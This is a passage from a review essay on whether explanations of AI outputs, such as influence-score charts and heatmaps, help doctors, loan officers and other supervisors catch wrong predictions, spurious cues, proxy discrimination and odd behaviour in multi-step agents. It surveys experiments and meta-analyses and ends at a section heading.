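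In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied how willing doctors were to accept wrong outputs. Ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients, along with an AI's prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. They saw SHAP scores and two other kinds of explanation for every case. Five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be.

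Participants agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. They preferred SHAP to the other two explanations because it was simple.

The explanations may not have caused this. Nobody saw the predictions without them, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often with the predictions alone. The right predictions came first, which may have built trust. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. Still, the study shows that doctors can find explanations clear and useful while agreeing with most of the wrong predictions they accompany.

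Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six explicitly measured whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported an increase, and 20 of the 22 that measured usefulness found that clinicians considered the explanations useful. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore get a much more favourable impression of the explanations than one that included some wrong predictions in its tests.

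Most of this research is also weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeon study was one of those eight. In another, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's advice on breast cancer. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and diagnoses less accurate, and had no effect on trust. In a third, emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps during real work and didn't change their diagnoses.

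### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, so researchers have pooled them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

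People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations didn't significantly change either difference. Almost half of the 370 results came from conditions with explanations, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of an effect. But this finding comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which is less reliable than showing and hiding the scores within one experiment.

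Who was better at the task mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
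| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the argument in the previous section that a person can only catch an agent's errors by knowing something about the task. It also means that supervision becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as agents improve, because more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews. (A lender might still want an officer to be accountable for the decision.)

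A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), finds that people do better with an explained AI than with no support, but that explanations add only small gains over the AI's output alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average reported.

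*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with an explanation to combining judgements that people and the AI make independently. The reanalysis covers 16 conditions with explanations and 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain AI advice, while combining independent judgements raised it by three percentage points. The independent method did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

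This suggests that a lender whose officers are reasonably good judges should ask them to record a decision before they see the agent's. Cases where the two decisions differ would get a second look, and no one would need to interpret a chart.

### Why the scores add so little

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an agent rejects a loan application because the income on the form doesn't match the payslip, and highlights both figures. The officer can compare them to see whether the agent is right. If the agent instead deducts nine points because the applicant recently moved, the officer can confirm the move, but not that the applicant will default. Fok and Weld think most tasks are like the second example, where no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

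The effort of checking matters too. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when accuracy earned a higher reward. On this view, people who accept wrong outputs may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, rather than been persuaded by the chart. If so, lenders could reduce overreliance by making checking easier or more rewarding, but only in tasks where a check is possible.

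Guo and colleagues approach the question through decision theory. They consider an ideal reader who knows exactly how every piece of available information relates to the truth, and who always makes the best decision. Let R be how well this reader does on average. Then

R(case, output, scores) = R(case, output)

The scores add nothing for the ideal reader, who already has the case and the output from which software computes them. Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem, described in the previous section, concerns explanations for people who bring no knowledge of the task, while Guo and colleagues' result concerns the ideal reader, who makes full use of the available information. An explanation can therefore improve decisions only for people in between, who have useful information but don't make full use of it.

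Before running an experiment with explanations, researchers can ask people to decide without them, estimate how much of the useful information those decisions already capture, and see how much is left for an explanation to supply. Guo and colleagues did this for the hotel reviews and for an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative.

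Bansal and colleagues tried four kinds of highlighting. One came from human experts, one supported the AI's preferred answer, one supported both possible answers, and one switched between the second and third kinds. The control group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence.

| Task | Change in accuracy from explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | +7 to +10 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 0 to +1 |
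| Positive or negative beer reviews | −2 to 0 |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve. But they can easily tell whether a reviewer liked a book, and the highlighting added almost no information beyond what their own decisions already used. Guo and colleagues conclude that a pilot without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result. They did this analysis after the outcomes were known, so the method would be more convincing if it predicted the results of a new experiment.

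They also dispute that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A pattern in the scores can be associated with errors without proving that any particular output is wrong. For example, Chen, Liao and colleagues found that positive and negative scores were more often nearly balanced when the AI was wrong. An officer who knew this could use it to choose cases for review.

Fok and Weld's argument is too strong as a general rule, but it describes the loan officer's position well. To use a pattern in the scores, the officer needs a record of how earlier cases turned out. Without one, the officer's main remaining option is to check the answer directly, which isn't possible for a loan that hasn't been repaid yet.

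### Where explanations have helped

Some gains come from persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI used several kinds of data to advise people, and explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, they would be right about 73% of the time with them. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations had about the same effect on people's willingness to follow good and bad advice, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. The gains on hotel reviews may have come about the same way, given how well the random heatmaps did.

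A lender could get the same kind of benefit by telling its officers how accurate the agent is and asking them to overrule it less often. The benefit also depends on the agent staying accurate. If the agent gets worse, an explanation that makes people more willing to accept its outputs will do harm.

Other gains come from designs that give people a reason to doubt the AI. In the two medical studies where explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong predictions, the explanations were designed to do this. One design made it harder for the doctor to simply accept the AI's advice, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. The similar examples in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, which came with the true answers, also gave people evidence that an output might be wrong. An ordinary chart of influence scores doesn't make advice harder to accept, present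 contrasting explanations or show the true answers to similar cases.

Feedback may have the same effect. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition that told participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice or feedback, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

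| Explanations shown | Number of results | Combination compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. This suggests that people can learn to use explanations once they see which ones accompany mistakes. The evidence is tentative because the estimate for explanations with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.48. Also, no experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

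A loan officer gets feedback of this kind late or never. A lender could partly make up for that by training officers on old applications, showing them the agent's output and scores and then whether the applicant repaid. Repayment can be observed only for applicants who received a loan, so officers would learn to recognise bad approvals much better than bad rejections.

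## Detecting a model that relies on the wrong inputs

An agent can give right answers for bad reasons, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on the word "Posting". The best-known successes of influence scores have come from exposing such agents. A chart of these scores might show an officer that the agent is unsound, even if it does little to help the officer decide a single application.

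### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

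| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of the snow, and hearing the same questions again may have prompted others to look harder. The students also knew from their courses that classifiers pick up spurious cues.

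A second experiment used people with no such training. Ribeiro and colleagues made a cleaner version of the newsgroup classifier by removing many of the words that wouldn't generalise. It scored lower than the first version on the original test messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on a new collection of web pages about Christianity and atheism (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. They were even better at this when software chose a varied set of messages to show them than when the messages were chosen at random.

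In a third experiment, workers crossed out words they thought irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in all, produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. The workers could do this without understanding the classifier, because they only had to see that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

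In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues named models that rely on the wrong inputs after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Their best-known example is an image classifier that relied on a source tag on the pictures.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The visit is informative because priests visit dying patients, but the predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed when priests visit.

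### What makes a cue easy to find

The snow, the source tag, the word "Posting" and the priest's visit are easy cues to catch. Each occupies a definite place in the input, so a display can mark it. The viewer can name it and knows without special study that it shouldn't decide the answer. But the viewer can catch a cue only if it appears in the cases they happen to look at.

Other cues, such as a sepia tone, lack one or more of these properties. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If the scanner leaves traces throughout the image, a heatmap could highlight the hip, where a doctor would want it to, even though the model was responding to those traces.

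Success stories are also a biased sample, because people can't report cues that they never noticed. To measure how often people miss a cue, researchers have to plant one themselves.

### Faults that researchers planted

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of birds and dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier then labelled empty skies as birds and empty forests as dogs 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the backgrounds.

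Fifteen attribution methods all reflected the model's reliance on the background to some degree. Their maps closely resembled the maps for the same background without an animal, with similarities between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. The methods did worse when the researchers planted a different fault by swapping the labels on a tenth of the training pictures. The maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much the same as they did with the correct labels.

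In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and a heatmap for each, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most people who saw the model that relied on backgrounds said the heatmap hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

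Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They relied less on the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because people can recognise dog breeds, and that the result may not hold for tasks people know nothing about. A loan officer, who can't spot wrong predictions in this way, would have to rely on the influence scores, which gave participants in this study less reason for doubt than the predictions did.

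### Searching without knowing what to look for

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help when nobody has named the cue in advance. They planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They paired each cue with a single answer, so the tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

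To check whether a model had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They kept models that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty ones, and models that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue as normal ones.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

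| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The heatmaps marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it, and on the dog photographs the difference between the two cases nearly disappeared. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in those photographs would have been as likely to suspect a sound model as a faulty one. Every method failed on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look.

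Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to look at, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two models' heatmaps on untagged images, reasoning that very similar maps would give no warning. They conclude that the methods fail this test, but their numbers don't clearly support this, because the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. The difference would still be of little use to a supervisor, because it doesn't reveal what is wrong and supervisors rarely have a sound copy of the model for comparison.

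They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated models that classify dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides heatmaps, the experiment tested explanations that measure how much the output depends on a user-defined concept and explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction.

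| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know about the cue, because none led them to reject the faulty model. This slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps. People who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers all answered "maybe" would probably sell the model. Only the concept method brought the rating down to 2, and only among people who knew about the cues. It also requires someone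 to define the suspicious concept first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on the same approach but scores explanation methods differently. It is more optimistic, arguing that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. A method that passes such a test must still make its warning clear to a person. Techniques other than heatmaps can also require prior knowledge. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on medical imaging, remarks that techniques for detecting bias often look for a single kind of bias and rely on knowing about it beforehand.

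### Biased models in front of clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test with professionals. It included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

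Clinicians first assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with ratings from an AI model. The ratings came from a normal model for three of these patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see the ratings with a heatmap on the X-ray.

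In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common at that age.

| Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratings alone | Ratings and heatmaps |
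|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference that chance could explain. The interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse than with no AI. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

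Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the problem with these heatmaps was obvious, since they highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. Why did the heatmaps fail in what should have been a fairly easy case?

One reason may be that many clinicians didn't know AI models could be systematically biased. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware of this. The cue was also harder to identify than snow. Clinicians saw a coloured patch outside the lungs and had to infer that it pointed to bone density, that bone density indicated age, and that the model was using a faulty rule based on age. A clinician who didn't make these inferences could have taken the patch for a crude or slightly misplaced heatmap.

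The tasks also differed, since Ribeiro's students had to say whether they trusted the classifier and how it worked, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients. A supervisor at work is usually in the clinicians' position, where the main task is to decide a case and assessing the model is secondary. The clinicians' study was an online survey of a fairly young group (median age 34), so clinicians with more experience or a real patient in front of them might have been more careful. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that training or a description in words might work better than an image.

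### Unfairness when sex or race scores zero

An agent can also rely on an input that is morally or legally wrong to use, even if that input predicts well. A supervisor can't rule this out by checking that the bar labelled "sex" or "race" is short or missing, because other features can stand in for the protected one, as time at an address can for age.

Suppose a lender finds that its agent gives men six points more than women, so it deletes sex from the inputs and retrains. The new agent subtracts 15 points for part-time work. If 60% of the women who apply work part time and 20% of the men do, women lose nine points on average and men lose three, so the gap is six points again. No chart will show a score for sex, and someone reading a woman's chart will think the −15 is only about her job.

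Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, note that researchers have found discrimination of this kind in systems that don't use demographic data directly, and that someone predicted it as early as 1991. Even when the agent uses sex, the score for sex can be zero if the baseline is a person of the same sex.

A high score for sex is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that a model is unfair. If part-time work predicts default among men but not among women, a lending agent needs the applicant's sex as an input to avoid penalising women for working part-time. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* treats unusually high importance for features such as race or gender as a possible sign of bias, and recommends combining the scores with measures of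 how the model treats each group. The group measures are essential because the retrained lending agent would pass any check based only on the score for sex.

### Displays that expose bias and displays that hide it

People can spot a model's reliance on a protected attribute when that attribute is on the chart. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, looked at seven scenarios from a model that recommended loans. The model had learned from census data that favoured men. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were identical except for sex, and the model approved only one of them.

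Participants who understood a display better tended to trust the model less, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.28). It was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, so participants seem to have lost trust because they noticed the unfairness. A separate group saw a fairer model, which the researchers had constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. This group perceived less bias (by 0.33 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.44), which are small to medium differences.

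Self-interest may have mattered more. Participants trusted the model far more (by 1.26 standard deviations) when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it would be right to refuse them, than when neither was true. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people who benefit from an agent are poor judges of its fairness.

The experiment also made the bias easy to find. Sex was one of only five features on the chart, and participants may have already expected AI to discriminate against women. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory just because sex and age were among its inputs. The study didn't test a model that used part-time work as a stand-in for sex, where participants wouldn't have had the clue of seeing sex on the chart.

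A designer can also leave the incriminating feature's score out of the explanation. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, the model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked.

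People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. The effect on fairness ratings was weaker, with significant differences for race but not for gender, overall bias or ethics.

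The researchers deliberately left out influence scores, because these would have revealed that the model relied on race and gender. The study therefore shows how a supplier could reassure supervisors without such scores, by filling the screen with accurate details that are irrelevant to the decision. It is not evidence that influence scores mislead people.

### Explaining the gap between groups

Daish and colleagues propose a display that is built for unfairness. It applies the idea of an influence score to the gap between groups, where an ordinary chart applies it to one person's output. Let S be the gap, such as the difference between how often the model's positive predictions are right for one ethnic group and for another. Shuffle the values of one feature among all the people in the data, measure the gap again, and repeat this K times:

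importanceⱼ = S − (1/K) Σ Sₖⱼ

Here Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th shuffle of feature j. If the gap in the lending example is the six-point difference in average scores, shuffling part-time work would remove it and give that feature an importance of about six. This display could reveal a stand-in that no single applicant's chart would show.

But their experiment didn't test that, because the AI and the numbers on the display were simulated. Forty-eight people decided whether to grant parole with no help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus the fairness display, in varying order. The recommendations were right half the time. Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates.

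| | Decisions per person | Reported gap in accuracy by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 17 points | about 19 points |
| Recommendations and fairness display | 32 | 11 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the display made decisions fairer. But participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and a gap measured from fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. The last column shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about as accurate as participants were in every condition. Chance accounts for almost all of the pattern. They say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions would settle whether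 the display made decisions fairer.

Participants rated the system as less usable with the display (65 out of 100) than with recommendations alone (73), though about 60% of their answers correctly identified which group the AI was supposed to be treating unfairly.

### One case at a time

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue is in a much better position to detect the problem than an overseer who watches cases arrive. For visible cues, the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues advises collecting inputs that contain the suspected cue and computing heatmaps for the answer that goes with it. The developer can then compare hundreds of these maps. A better test, which needs no explanation, is to paste the cue onto clean images and count how often the answer changes. The researchers confirmed their own planted faults this way. Once someone has a definite suspicion, influence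 scores are mostly a slower and less certain way to check it, and they are mainly useful for suggesting what to check.

An overseer gets few chances to suspect that a model relies on the wrong inputs. If one X-ray in 50 carries a hospital tag, a radiologist who reads 20 a day with the AI will see a tagged one every two or three days, along with many maps that highlight odd spots for harmless reasons. Unfairness through a stand-in is even harder to notice, because it appears only when someone compares groups.

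The overseer knows things that the developer may not, such as a change in the hospital's visiting rules or the fact that most part-time applicants at this branch are mothers. A lender could use that knowledge by having officers report scores that keep bothering them and passing each report to someone who can test the agent on thousands of cases. If an officer wondered about the deductions for part-time work, the developer could shuffle that feature and see whether the gap between men and women closed, so the officer wouldn't have to decide whether 15 points was too many.

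## Agents that act over many steps

The agents in the previous sections give one output per case. Many agents now work through a task in steps, and each action changes the situation they face next. Suppose the first lender also uses an agent to deal with overdue loans. The agent reads the account, then chooses whether to send a reminder, wait, telephone, offer a repayment plan or start court proceedings. It chooses again after each reply. The loan officer can watch the agent and stop it at any point.

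If every step comes with its own chart, an agent that handles 40 accounts a day in six steps each can give the officer 240 charts a day. A step may also look odd because it serves a later goal. For example, the agent may do nothing for nine days about a missed payment because the borrower gets paid on the tenth day, and waiting until then makes a repayment plan more likely to succeed. The chart explains the current action only from the current inputs, so it shows that the date counted most but leaves out the later step that makes the wait sensible. The officer may then think the agent is neglecting the account.

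The officer also has to distinguish influence scores from goal weights. An influence score measures how much an input mattered to an action. A goal weight is the value of a result in the agent's objective, such as a thousand recovered or a complaint received. A missing phone number will strongly influence whether the agent calls, although phone numbers have no value in its objective. Complaints may have a large goal weight and still get no influence score at a step where no available action would cause one.

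In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the goal weights are part of a formula called the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of results, the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action is

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ × Φⱼ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, wⱼ is the weight of goal j, and Φⱼ is how much of result j the agent predicts if it takes the action and then acts as usual. Later results usually count for a little less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q.

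### Heatmaps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested displays of both inputs and goals on 124 people who were not majoring in computer science and had never taken an AI course. They gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of the objects around it at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its own side. Damage to the tank carried over to the next map, so attacking a strong fort could earn more points immediately but shorten the game.

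One group saw heatmaps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. The heatmaps coloured each object according to how much the agent's estimate changed when that object alone was altered, for example when a big fort was turned into a small one. Brightness showed only the size of the change, so a bright object could have raised the estimate or lowered it. The reward bars split the estimate for each action into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. In the formula above, each bar corresponds to wⱼ × Φⱼ, so a bar can be long because the goal has a heavy weight or because the agent predicts a lot of that result.

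At each decision point, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic facts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. This is limited evidence that people need both, because Anderson and colleagues also found that participants who saw reward bars, with or without heatmaps, did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heatmaps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may have provided most of the benefit, but the study is too small to tell how much the heatmaps added.

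The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. Eight participants, who had all seen the bars, noticed that it predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had an alternative. But it had sometimes acted at random during training, and its estimates still included the penalties for those random attacks. The mistake was in Φ, not w. A supervisor who mistook the bar for a goal weight might have thought the penalty for harming friends was too high and wrongly reduced it.

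People who saw reward bars found the task about half a standard deviation more mentally demanding than those who saw only heatmaps. People who saw both explanations felt more pressed for time than would be expected from the separate effects of bars and heatmaps.

They also weren't reliably better at forward simulation. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations predicted correctly just by assuming the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

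The reward bars did seem to help participants predict one strange behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever another enemy was present, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. None of the six kinds of reward covered damage to enemy tanks. At one decision point, fewer than a quarter of participants predicted that the agent would leave the tank alone, and about two-thirds of those who did had seen reward bars. A heatmap can show that a tank affected an estimate, but people are more likely to notice from the bars that destroying one earns nothing.

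### Choosing which moments to show

Nobody can inspect every step of a long task, so someone has to choose what the supervisor sees. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of choosing with 133 people and three agents that played Pac-Man. One agent learned from the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

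Participants watched short videos built around five moments of play. Some saw randomly chosen moments, which were mostly typical. Others saw moments an algorithm selected because the agent's estimate for its best action was far above its estimate for the next best, with near-duplicates left out. Half of each group also saw a green heatmap over the game. Participants then chose the better player from each pair of agents, where guessing would be right half the time. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

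| Video summary | Chose the better player | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Typical moments with heatmaps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Decisive moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Decisive moments with heatmaps | 71% | 2.55 |

Showing decisive moments helped more than adding heatmaps, which didn't significantly improve either result. Huber and colleagues tested only whether heatmaps improved results, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the drop from 1.50 to 0.73 was real. Among people who saw decisive moments, those with heatmaps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area close to Pac-Man, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.088).

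Most participants didn't mention the heatmaps when they justified their answers, and some people in the pilot studies misread them. Highlighting spread over the screen meant that the agent hadn't yet learned what was important, but these people thought it was a sign of a good agent because the agent seemed to be considering more information. They made a mistake in comparison as much as in reading, because they had the wrong idea of what good play looks like on a heatmap.

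Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels, a spurious cue, to the game screen during training. Heatmaps did help people without AI expertise identify agents that had learned to use the hints and ignore the game.

Picking moments by the agent's own estimates can also miss important choices. If the agent wrongly rates two actions as equally good, the gap between its estimates is small and the algorithm will leave the moment out. Suppose the lender's agent gives the same rating to writing to a borrower's home and writing to their workplace, where colleagues might open the letter. A summary of decisive moments would probably omit this choice, although the officer would want to know about it.

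Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation, but for single answers instead of a sequence of actions. They divided 286 people among eight conditions, including feature scores, decision trees, similar cases and no explanation. Participants answered questions about short scenarios with help from a simulated agent, whose suggestions were wrong on five of the 14 main questions. The conditions didn't differ significantly in accuracy, trust or how often people followed the suggestions.

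The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when a suggestion was wrong, they made the explanation support it. They also told participants that a different agent was answering each question, so nobody could learn how any one agent tended to behave. A loan officer who watches the same agent for months could learn this, but this experiment can't show whether feature scores would help.

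### Showing the goals or showing the behaviour

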